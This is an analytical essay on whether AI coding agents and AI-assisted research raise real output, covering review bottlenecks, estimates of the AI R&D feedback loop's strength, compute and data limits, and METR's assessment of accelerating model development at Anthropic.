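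After companies introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. The rate at which companies closed tickets, which track tasks and whole features, showed no statistically significant change. The tickets didn't get bigger or more complex either, so the companies weren't delivering more per ticket. Chen and Stratton counted tickets, although UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes the result as one about releases. Their result also doesn't rule out a small increase in the rate at which tickets were closed.

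Chen and Stratton blame code review. Hale (2026) reports in *AI agents are great at writing new code* that the average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Other press accounts give the same increase, 49 per cent. A summary list in Hale's article wrongly gives 49 per cent as the increase in reviewers' comments, which rose by 35 per cent. Reviewers also asked for changes almost twice as often.

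A modest rise in volume can cause a delay of that size. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(capacity − arrivals). If reviewers can handle 100 pull requests a week and receive 60, then 23 per cent more arrivals would increase that time by about 53 per cent. But a delay does not by itself reduce output. A company that merges every change three and a half days later still merges as many per month. Review can cancel the gain only if it also takes people away from other work, or if the extra pull requests do little to complete features. The near-doubling of requests for changes suggests that some of the extra effort went into rework.

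*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm that avoided the queue. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the firm set no limit on their AI use. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes in the output of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

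By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, a factor of 2.09. After removing everything that affected the whole company in a given month, He and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.46 to AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

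The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Automated review filled most of the gap, and its coverage rose from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

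Careful review didn't get faster. Among merged pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped this review.

Limited human review is also common elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests made by people working with AI on open-source projects had received no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people at 224 organisations that develop AI typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it.

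### Defects, tests and users

Skipping human review does little harm if the code is good or the tests catch its mistakes. He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which they call essentially flat, but the share left unmerged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) similarly found that in popular open-source projects, agents' code needed no more follow-up work per line in its first 90 days than people's code did.

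But developers revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged changes that agents had proposed to make programs faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that its tests didn't cover. The sample is small and covers only one kind of change, but 12 of the 30 had counted as finished work without delivering the claimed improvement. Only 11 per cent of all 1,262 performance fixes in the study came with a speed test or benchmark.

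Even software that works may find no users. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, except on SourceForge, where it changed little. But total use of apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to find them.

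Their data leave out software that companies write for themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) discusses customers who use agents to build their own tools, and app store downloads would not show this use. Demand also constrains the feedback loop less in AI research. A tool that finds faults in training runs can be valuable even if its only user is one AI company.

### Why the results differ

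| | Chen and Stratton | Demirer and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Everyone at over 700 companies | Developers on GitHub who adopted AI | Developers at one company |
| Gain in pull requests | 23% | About 150% | 109%, of which they attribute 46% to AI |
| Last stage counted | Closed tickets: no significant change | Releases: 30% more; app use: no rise | Merges: rate fell from 91% to 85% |

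The studies disagree even about pull requests, which all three counted, partly because they averaged over different groups of people. Demirer and colleagues measured people who had chosen to start using a tool, and the percentage gains were largest for those who had been least active. Someone who goes from two pull requests a month to five, for example, has gained 150 per cent. Chen and Stratton's averages cover whole companies, so they can include employees who rarely used an agent.

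Measured gains also depend on how long developers have used AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a developer's output rose by only about 12 per cent when they adopted AI but had roughly doubled after nine months of use. By March 2026, 95 per cent of the companies that Chen and Stratton studied had introduced agents, many of them recently. A study of the first few months would find small gains even if large ones came later.

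The single company was also unusually well suited to AI help, and He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. Even there, adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code projects created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, too little to distinguish from no effect. The share of agents' pull requests that gets merged also varies between companies. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports data from the software vendor LinearB in which the best organisations merged 79 per cent within 30 days and the weakest merged 37 per cent.

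The estimated gain also depends on the statistical method. He and colleagues' basic estimate of the average effect of adoption is 42 per cent. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Their argument is reasonable, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

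Chen and Stratton's flat result and He and colleagues' doubling conflict less than they seem to, because He and colleagues had no ticket or release records. They found that pull requests for new features grew 2.1-fold with AI at April 2026 usage levels. That is encouraging, but one feature can take several pull requests, so a company can merge twice as many without completing twice as many features.

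### Half a million lines in 11 days

A port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, shows how much one engineer can do when the main bottlenecks are missing. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different language or system without changing its behaviour. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, completed a port of 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. AI agents wrote the code and one engineer supervised. At 500 lines an hour, an engineer would need about 27 working weeks just to read it.

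One person could supervise so much work because Bun already had a test suite. Bun runs JavaScript, so tests written in JavaScript can check both the old and new versions. An agent can run them as soon as it finishes a piece of code, see what still fails and try again without waiting for anybody. The supervisor can then concentrate on the failures. This automates most of the checking that held up pull requests in Chen and Stratton's companies.

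The old program also removed the need for a specification. When the tests didn't settle what the new code should do, the agents could check what the old code did. Nobody had to decide which features to build or find users for them. A comparison based only on those 11 days leaves out the years people spent writing Bun and its tests.

Tests can't confirm behaviour they don't cover, as Qi and colleagues' results show. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist who caught an agent's physically invalid calculation even though the code had passed its numerical tests. Without a comparison, we can't tell how much the test suite sped up Bun's port. One way to find out would be to hide half of a similar program's tests from the agents, then count how many of the hidden tests the finished port fails.

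Some AI research resembles the Bun port. If engineers move working training code to a new chip, they can check the results against the old version's. But researchers designing a new training method don't have an old version that already does what they want. The leverage in the port is therefore good evidence about rewriting and optimising software, but much weaker evidence about research as a whole.

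### Whether the gain is lost or late

The field studies are consistent with two possibilities. Bottlenecks may continue to limit the gain, because people can check only so much code and writing it faster just leaves more waiting to be checked. Or the gain may come later, once companies have moved people and AI to the stages that cause the delays.

A small model shows how much depends on that move. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This is the ε of the earlier uplift formula, and a value so close to zero means that extra code is a poor substitute for people to check it. If writing and reviewing matter equally, then

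output = (½W⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3)

where W is the amount of code written and R is the amount of review, both starting at 1. The table shows output after AI makes writing ten times as fast.

| | Staff stay where they are | Staff move to where they help most |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up only writing | 1.26 | 2.03 |
| AI also doubles the speed of review | 2.51 | 3.56 |

If no staff move to review and review stays slow, even infinitely fast coding could not raise output above 1.26. In the top right-hand case, staff spend 85 per cent of their time on review, up from 50 per cent. The companies Chen and Stratton studied had raised the share of employees who review code by only 14 per cent. Share of staff and share of time are different measures, but the companies seem to have made only a small part of the possible adjustment.

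There is some evidence that adjustment helps. He and colleagues compare their company's slow start to the computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms reorganised their work. Dubach notes that DORA, a long-running survey programme on software delivery, linked AI adoption to slightly lower delivery throughput in 2024 but higher throughput in 2025. The 2025 survey also linked adoption to less stable software, so part of the gain may have come from sacrificing quality.

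*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that agents can take over review altogether. Its main evidence is that the share of problems agents solved in a well-known coding benchmark rose from under 2 per cent to over 70 per cent in about two years. But that benchmark judges solutions by a project's existing tests, while reviewers are most useful for what those tests don't cover. In practice, 80 per cent of Chen and Stratton's companies were using some AI review by March 2026, yet AI wrote only 23 per cent of review comments. Chen and Stratton accept that better AI code could shrink the bottleneck, but their data do not yet show this.

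The two accounts predict different results from measurements that researchers could make.

| Measurement | If bottlenecks absorb the gain | If the gain arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Features completed a year or more after a company adopts agents | No clear rise | A rise, starting with the earliest adopters |
| Review time, for a constant share of changes that people check | Stays long | Falls back |
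| Defects found a year or more after merging | Rise as unchecked code builds up | Stay level |
| Finished features when a trial gives AI help to reviewers | Little change, because another stage becomes the limit | A rise |

The constant share in the second row is essential because overall review time fell at He and colleagues' company without anyone reviewing faster. That measure alone would have supported the wrong account. The first row only requires more time. Nearly all of Chen and Stratton's companies had agents by March 2026, so by March 2027 the same records could show whether a year of experience makes a difference.

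A late gain would still be only part of what the feedback loop needs, because each new model also has to make developers more productive than the last one did. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that the main experiments and company studies instead compare having AI with not having it. He et al. tried to measure the gain from each new model at three releases, but could not separate the models' effect from developers' growing use of AI. When they tested a made-up release in August 2025, a month with no new model, the apparent jump was as large as those at the real releases.

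## Estimate whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop in AI research in mid-2026 was a little over half as strong as needed to sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips. This is the best published estimate, but they called it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Plausible changes to its inputs can lower the estimate to less than a fifth of the required strength or raise it slightly above the required strength.

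### The calculation

In Cunningham and colleagues' units, the earlier condition for a self-sustaining loop is

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency to triple every year, based on a 2024 estimate that covers only pre-training. They assume research effort also triples every year, since staff and chips have been growing at about that rate. The return is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

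The 6.5 is the number of ECI points a model gains when its training compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, which is equivalent to the 4.5 points per doubling used earlier. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a better algorithm raises the index by as much as the compute it saves would have.

With those two values, each ECI point has to add at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort. (This is the earlier 17 per cent in logarithmic form, which lets us add the gains from successive points.) Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the tipping point if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

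Nobody has measured that gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues infer it from uplift. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold uplift over 16 points works out to ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. The uplift over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold for the loop to reach the tipping point.

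Algorithms that become three times as efficient each year add about 7 ECI points a year. At 9 per cent each, those points raise research effort by about 62 per cent on a logarithmic scale. But producing them took a threefold rise in research effort, which is 110 per cent on the same scale. The improvement in AI therefore supplies a little over half of the growth in research effort needed to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

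### How the answer changes with the inputs

The table gives the strength of the loop for three levels of uplift and three rates of algorithmic progress, with everything else unchanged.

| Uplift over 16 points | Gain per point | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2% | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.18 |

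Only the bottom right-hand case passes the tipping point. Tenfold growth is Anson Ho's best guess in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI that tries to include gains from post-training. His 80 per cent interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, the return to research rises to 2.1, each ECI point has to add only 7 per cent to research effort, and an uplift of 3.2 would be enough.

However, at 6.5 points for each e-fold gain, a tenfold rise in efficiency would add 15 points a year to the ECI, which is the index's entire annual rise and leaves nothing to attribute to growth in training compute. This is possible, since Ho notes that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, but tenfold is near the highest rate consistent with the index. The sixfold column also uses 6.5 points, whereas Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate came with a flatter relationship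 of about 4 points. Using both of their figures brings the strength for a fourfold uplift back down to 0.57.

The tenfold case also mixes figures from different periods. If AI was already speeding up research when efficiency grew tenfold, research effort was growing more than threefold, so the return to research was lower than 2.1.

There are stronger reasons to lower the uplift. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, and research needs chips too. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If companies divide their money sensibly, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, so making labour four times as productive raises research effort by only 4^(1/3), or 1.6 times. The strength of the loop then falls from 0.56 to 0.19. In METR's survey, the median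 uplift in value rose from 1.3 to 2 in a year, which also gives a strength of 0.19, before any allowance for chips.

The loop's strength can also be estimated without surveys of uplift. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that one ECI point improves AI researchers' work by as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more of them. Multiplying this range by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the gain in research effort per point. For that gain to reach 15 per cent, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running them. No AI company has published its share, but if it were a tenth, the loop's strength would be between 0.1 and 0.2. The range of 15 to 30 per cent comes from work published in 2023, so it could be different for newer models.

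These figures are averages, and the gain per point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points raised uplift to 1.5 and the next 8 raised it to 4. The recent gain would then be 12 per cent per point, and the loop's strength would be 0.8. If the entire fourfold uplift came from the last 8 points, each of them added 17 per cent, and the loop would already be past its tipping point despite the 9 per cent average. A company could tell these cases apart by measuring uplift the same way at every release.

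### Estimates for fully automated research

Most earlier estimates concern a later stage, when AI does all the research. If we ignore experiments, the tipping point at that stage is a return to research (r) of 1.

Epoch AI found its best data in Stockfish, a chess program whose developers measure how much each change improves its play. It converted these improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, then compared them with the number of tests the developers had run. The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, just over one standard error below the tipping point of 1. Its median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving were above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate, and none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Estimates for the US economy as a whole are only 0.25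 to 0.32, so software research seems to have unusually high returns.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes that r for AI software is probably above 1. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training, which leaves out post-training, and about four months for running costs, which includes cheaper hardware. It then compares that rate with growth in the number of human researchers. If we use Cunningham and colleagues' threefold growth in research effort instead, a six-month doubling time gives an r of 1.26.

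The choice of input affects these estimates as much as the measure of progress does. Companies' compute has grown faster than their staff, so counting only people makes research look more productive. Leaving out academic researchers, whose ideas companies also use, could bias r downward if the number of academics grows more slowly than company staff.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also fitted a model to AI research. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but in Jones's model r can still exceed 1 while ideas get harder to find.

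Naam gives the most pessimistic estimate of today's loop, which he says would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Such a multiple depends on whether it refers to loop strength or uplift. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the loop has to become 1.8 times as strong, but uplift has to become three times as large, because each point multiplies uplift by the same factor. If Naam's multiple refers to loop strength, today's loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which corresponds to an uplift of only 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points. That is well below what Anthropic's staff report, but it is consistent with the evidence on typical developers in early 2026.

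| Estimate | Stage of automation | Result (tipping point = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Mid-2026 | 0.56 |
| Naam | 2026 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Epoch AI, chess | AI does all the research | 0.83 |
| Epoch AI, four other fields | AI does all the research | Medians above 1, but uncertain |
| Forethought | AI does all the research | Probably above 1 |

Eth and Davidson can therefore be right about a fully automated loop even if Cunningham and colleagues, or Naam, are right about the present one. Naam's multiple is also a poor guide to how far away the tipping point is. In the earlier Amdahl's law example, raising the automated share of research from half to 93 per cent increased the gain per point more than eightfold, while the models improved at a constant rate.

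### Chips for experiments

A fully automated loop would still need chips to test ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) set two conditions for an explosion. AI has to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find, and research labour has to be a good enough substitute for computing power.

The table illustrates the second condition, assuming that labour and experiments start out equally important and that the number of chips stays fixed. Each column uses a different elasticity of substitution (ε in the earlier uplift formula).

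| Research labour | Research effort if ε = 0.5 | If ε = 1 | If ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, research effort can at most double, so the loop fades however high the return to research is. If it is 2, careful thought can replace many experiments, so labour accounts for a growing share of the result and an r above 1 is eventually enough to sustain the loop.

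Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. This may be because doubling the number of researchers gives nearly the same result in all three columns, as the table's top row shows. The columns differ substantially only when the number of researchers grows much more, relative to chips, than it has at companies so far.

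The same problem affects one of Cunningham and colleagues' own proposals, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Few managers could tell a 33 per cent gain from a 46 per cent gain. Another proposal is to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive with people, but a company could use AI agents instead and vary the amount of labour a hundredfold.

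Experiments do seem to matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas work in small training runs but fail in large ones. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. That helps less if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models, because companies tend to use efficiency gains to make those models more capable rather than to train them with less compute.

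### Gains that grow with compute

Some of what looks like research progress may come from larger training runs. Ho describes an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In a small training run of 10^15 operations, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same result. With 30 times as much compute, the Transformer's advantage grew to 26-fold.

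At that rate, if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 1.9-fold a year without any new ideas. A researcher who compared old and new models would count this as algorithmic progress. Extrapolating to the largest training runs, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of a 20,000-fold gain to two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

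If compute stopped growing, this part of the progress would stop too. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it further has no effect. An automated research team could therefore invent better algorithms but have to wait for more chips to use them.

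The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so applying them to runs of 10^23 means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. The pattern may also have arisen because companies expected to have more compute every year and looked for algorithms that would exploit it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company with fixed compute might instead look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do.

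Ho thinks that faster efficiency growth makes an explosion more likely and that dependence on scale makes it less likely. After reviewing the evidence, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before. He still sees about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year of AI research being automated.

### Data and the easiest improvements

Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could explain tenfold progress a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He attributes much of the gain to better training data.

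Part of that gain is weak evidence about the loop's strength. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the ability of the model it copied, for 3 per cent of the training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, and copying that model doesn't produce a better one. Companies also pay human experts for data. If those purchases raise efficiency but aren't counted as research effort, estimates of the return to research are too high.

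The loop would strengthen if AI could make its own training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this already works for mathematics and code because checking an answer is easier than finding one. A model can write many problems, and its developers keep only those whose solutions pass the check. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many practice environments for reinforcement learning as exist now. But an environment needs a way to score results, and nobody has a quick, reliable way to score judgement about which research to pursue.

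Even where scoring is easy, the improvements may run out. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples, where agents quickly take the ones they can reach. Suppose a training program has 100 possible improvements and a model can recognise 20 of them. Running ten times as many copies finds those 20 sooner but finds no others, so spending more on the same model soon stops helping. A better model would still help, because it might recognise 40.

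METR's test of how well agents could speed up the training of a small language model is consistent with this. Agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while the return on human labour fell more slowly. The evidence is limited because it comes from one contest, and people had already found many of the easy improvements.

The 0.56 leaves out a second loop. Some algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the two loops add up, so the second would have to contribute 0.44 to bring the total to 1. METR's results suggest that the second loop is weak at present, because extra AI researchers soon have little left to find.

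### The loop through revenue

So far we have assumed that compute is fixed or supplied from outside. But better AI also earns money, which buys more chips and data to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues draw on a 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which shows how to combine this loop with the one inside research. Here too the loops' strengths add up, so together they can accelerate progress even when neither could alone.

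Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate the revenue loop, but a rough calculation shows that it could be large. They report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If better AI caused all of that growth, each of the ECI's 15 points a year would add about 7 per cent to revenue. If chip purchases rise in proportion, the extra training compute adds 7 per cent × 6.5, or 0.48, to the strength of the loop. Extra chips for experiments and for running AI researchers add another 0.32 if such chips account for two-thirds of research spending. With the original 0.56, the total is 1.36, or 0.96 if better AI caused only half of the revenue growth.

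These figures are illustrative and probably overstate the loop's strength. Some revenue comes from customers only now adopting existing products, and some growth comes from companies having more chips to serve customers. Investors fund much of the companies' spending based on their expectations, so chip purchases may not follow revenue closely. The loop also has physical and political limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Eventually, the size of the economy limits how much anyone can spend on chips.

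Even so, progress could still accelerate through the revenue loop if the software loop is below its tipping point. Forethought makes a similar argument about AI that improves chip design and production, and thinks acceleration is very likely eventually if AI automates both of these as well as software.

The revenue loop also makes a company's progress harder to interpret, because faster progress alone doesn't show which loop is responsible. After METR reported in November 2026 that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, some critics replied that the company's compute spending had grown even faster, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by an OpenAI employee.

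## Compare the estimate with what AI companies' records show

METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that, by October 2026, the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. A feedback loop as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimate would produce close to a doubling, so the speed-up doesn't require a loop past its tipping point. But it could also be a temporary surge, or the first year of an acceleration that continues. Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence that might help outsiders tell which.

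### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what its staff saw, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, training compute and spending on AI agents. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

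METR measured progress on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

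METR had not expected this. It had reasoned that research gets harder and depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably need remarkable growth in other inputs (*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening). The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. The public can't see most of the data, but people who expected a smaller effect changed their minds after seeing them, which is some evidence that the effect is larger than they had thought.

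METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute still contributed to progress, but its growth didn't speed up, so research must have sped up by more than the 1.9 times estimated for total progress. In Ho and colleagues' central estimate, compute supplied a little under half of earlier progress. If it kept adding the same amount each year, the rest of the progress must have come about 2.6 times as fast as before.

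This partly answers the critics who pointed to Anthropic's growing compute budget. But METR's statement is about training compute, and companies also use chips to run experiments and AI agents. If Anthropic needed many more chips to run its agents, AI could be the immediate cause of the speed-up, but progress would still depend on buying more chips and so would not be self-sustaining.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up in late 2025 but could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helps people do research and rarely does it alone, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work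 would soon matter more.

METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress over the next 12 months and saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also doesn't show that progress will accelerate, because a feedback loop can run for years without hitting a bottleneck and still be too weak to accelerate by itself.

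### How much the doubling depends on METR's choices

METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The AECI result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look slow by comparison.

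The AECI also covers only well-specified tasks, whose answers can be checked with a program or a marking scheme. Success on these tasks can exaggerate how useful a model is. In a March 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that had passed the tests in a leading coding benchmark. Estimated growth rates would be unaffected if that share stayed constant, but too high if companies increasingly trained models on tasks that a program can check.

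METR also lists reasons why the doubling could be an underestimate. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, further automation could speed up research more, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world. METR's researchers still disagree about the evidence, although most of those who worked on the project accept the estimate of about two.

Outsiders can't settle that disagreement. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but it concedes that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended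 the redactions, arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors speed up too. That is plausible, but the same details would also help outsiders judge how long the speed-up might last.

METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. In CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, experts raised the broader concern that AI companies choose their own reviewers. But in this case, the reviewer reached a less reassuring conclusion than the company had published.

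In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

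Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two documents from the company. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November, it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, but the second is partly a forecast, so it adds little to METR's measurement. On 5 November, McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would, within weeks, publish its own analysis of the pace of its progress.

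### Anthropic's figures for code, staff and automation

Anthropic's other internal figures also rose during 2026, most of them by much more than a factor of two.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Merged code per engineer per day | 1 in 2021–2024 | 8 in the second quarter of 2026 |
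| Uplift that staff reported | 4, then about 6 with Claude Mythos 5 | About 12 in October 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |

The first row is weak evidence of how much faster people work. If Claude writes 80 per cent of the code, people may be working five times as fast, or they may spend as many hours instructing Claude and checking the results as they used to spend typing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warns that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

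Staff reported the twelvefold uplift in informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain differs from the company's. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the wording of its questions.

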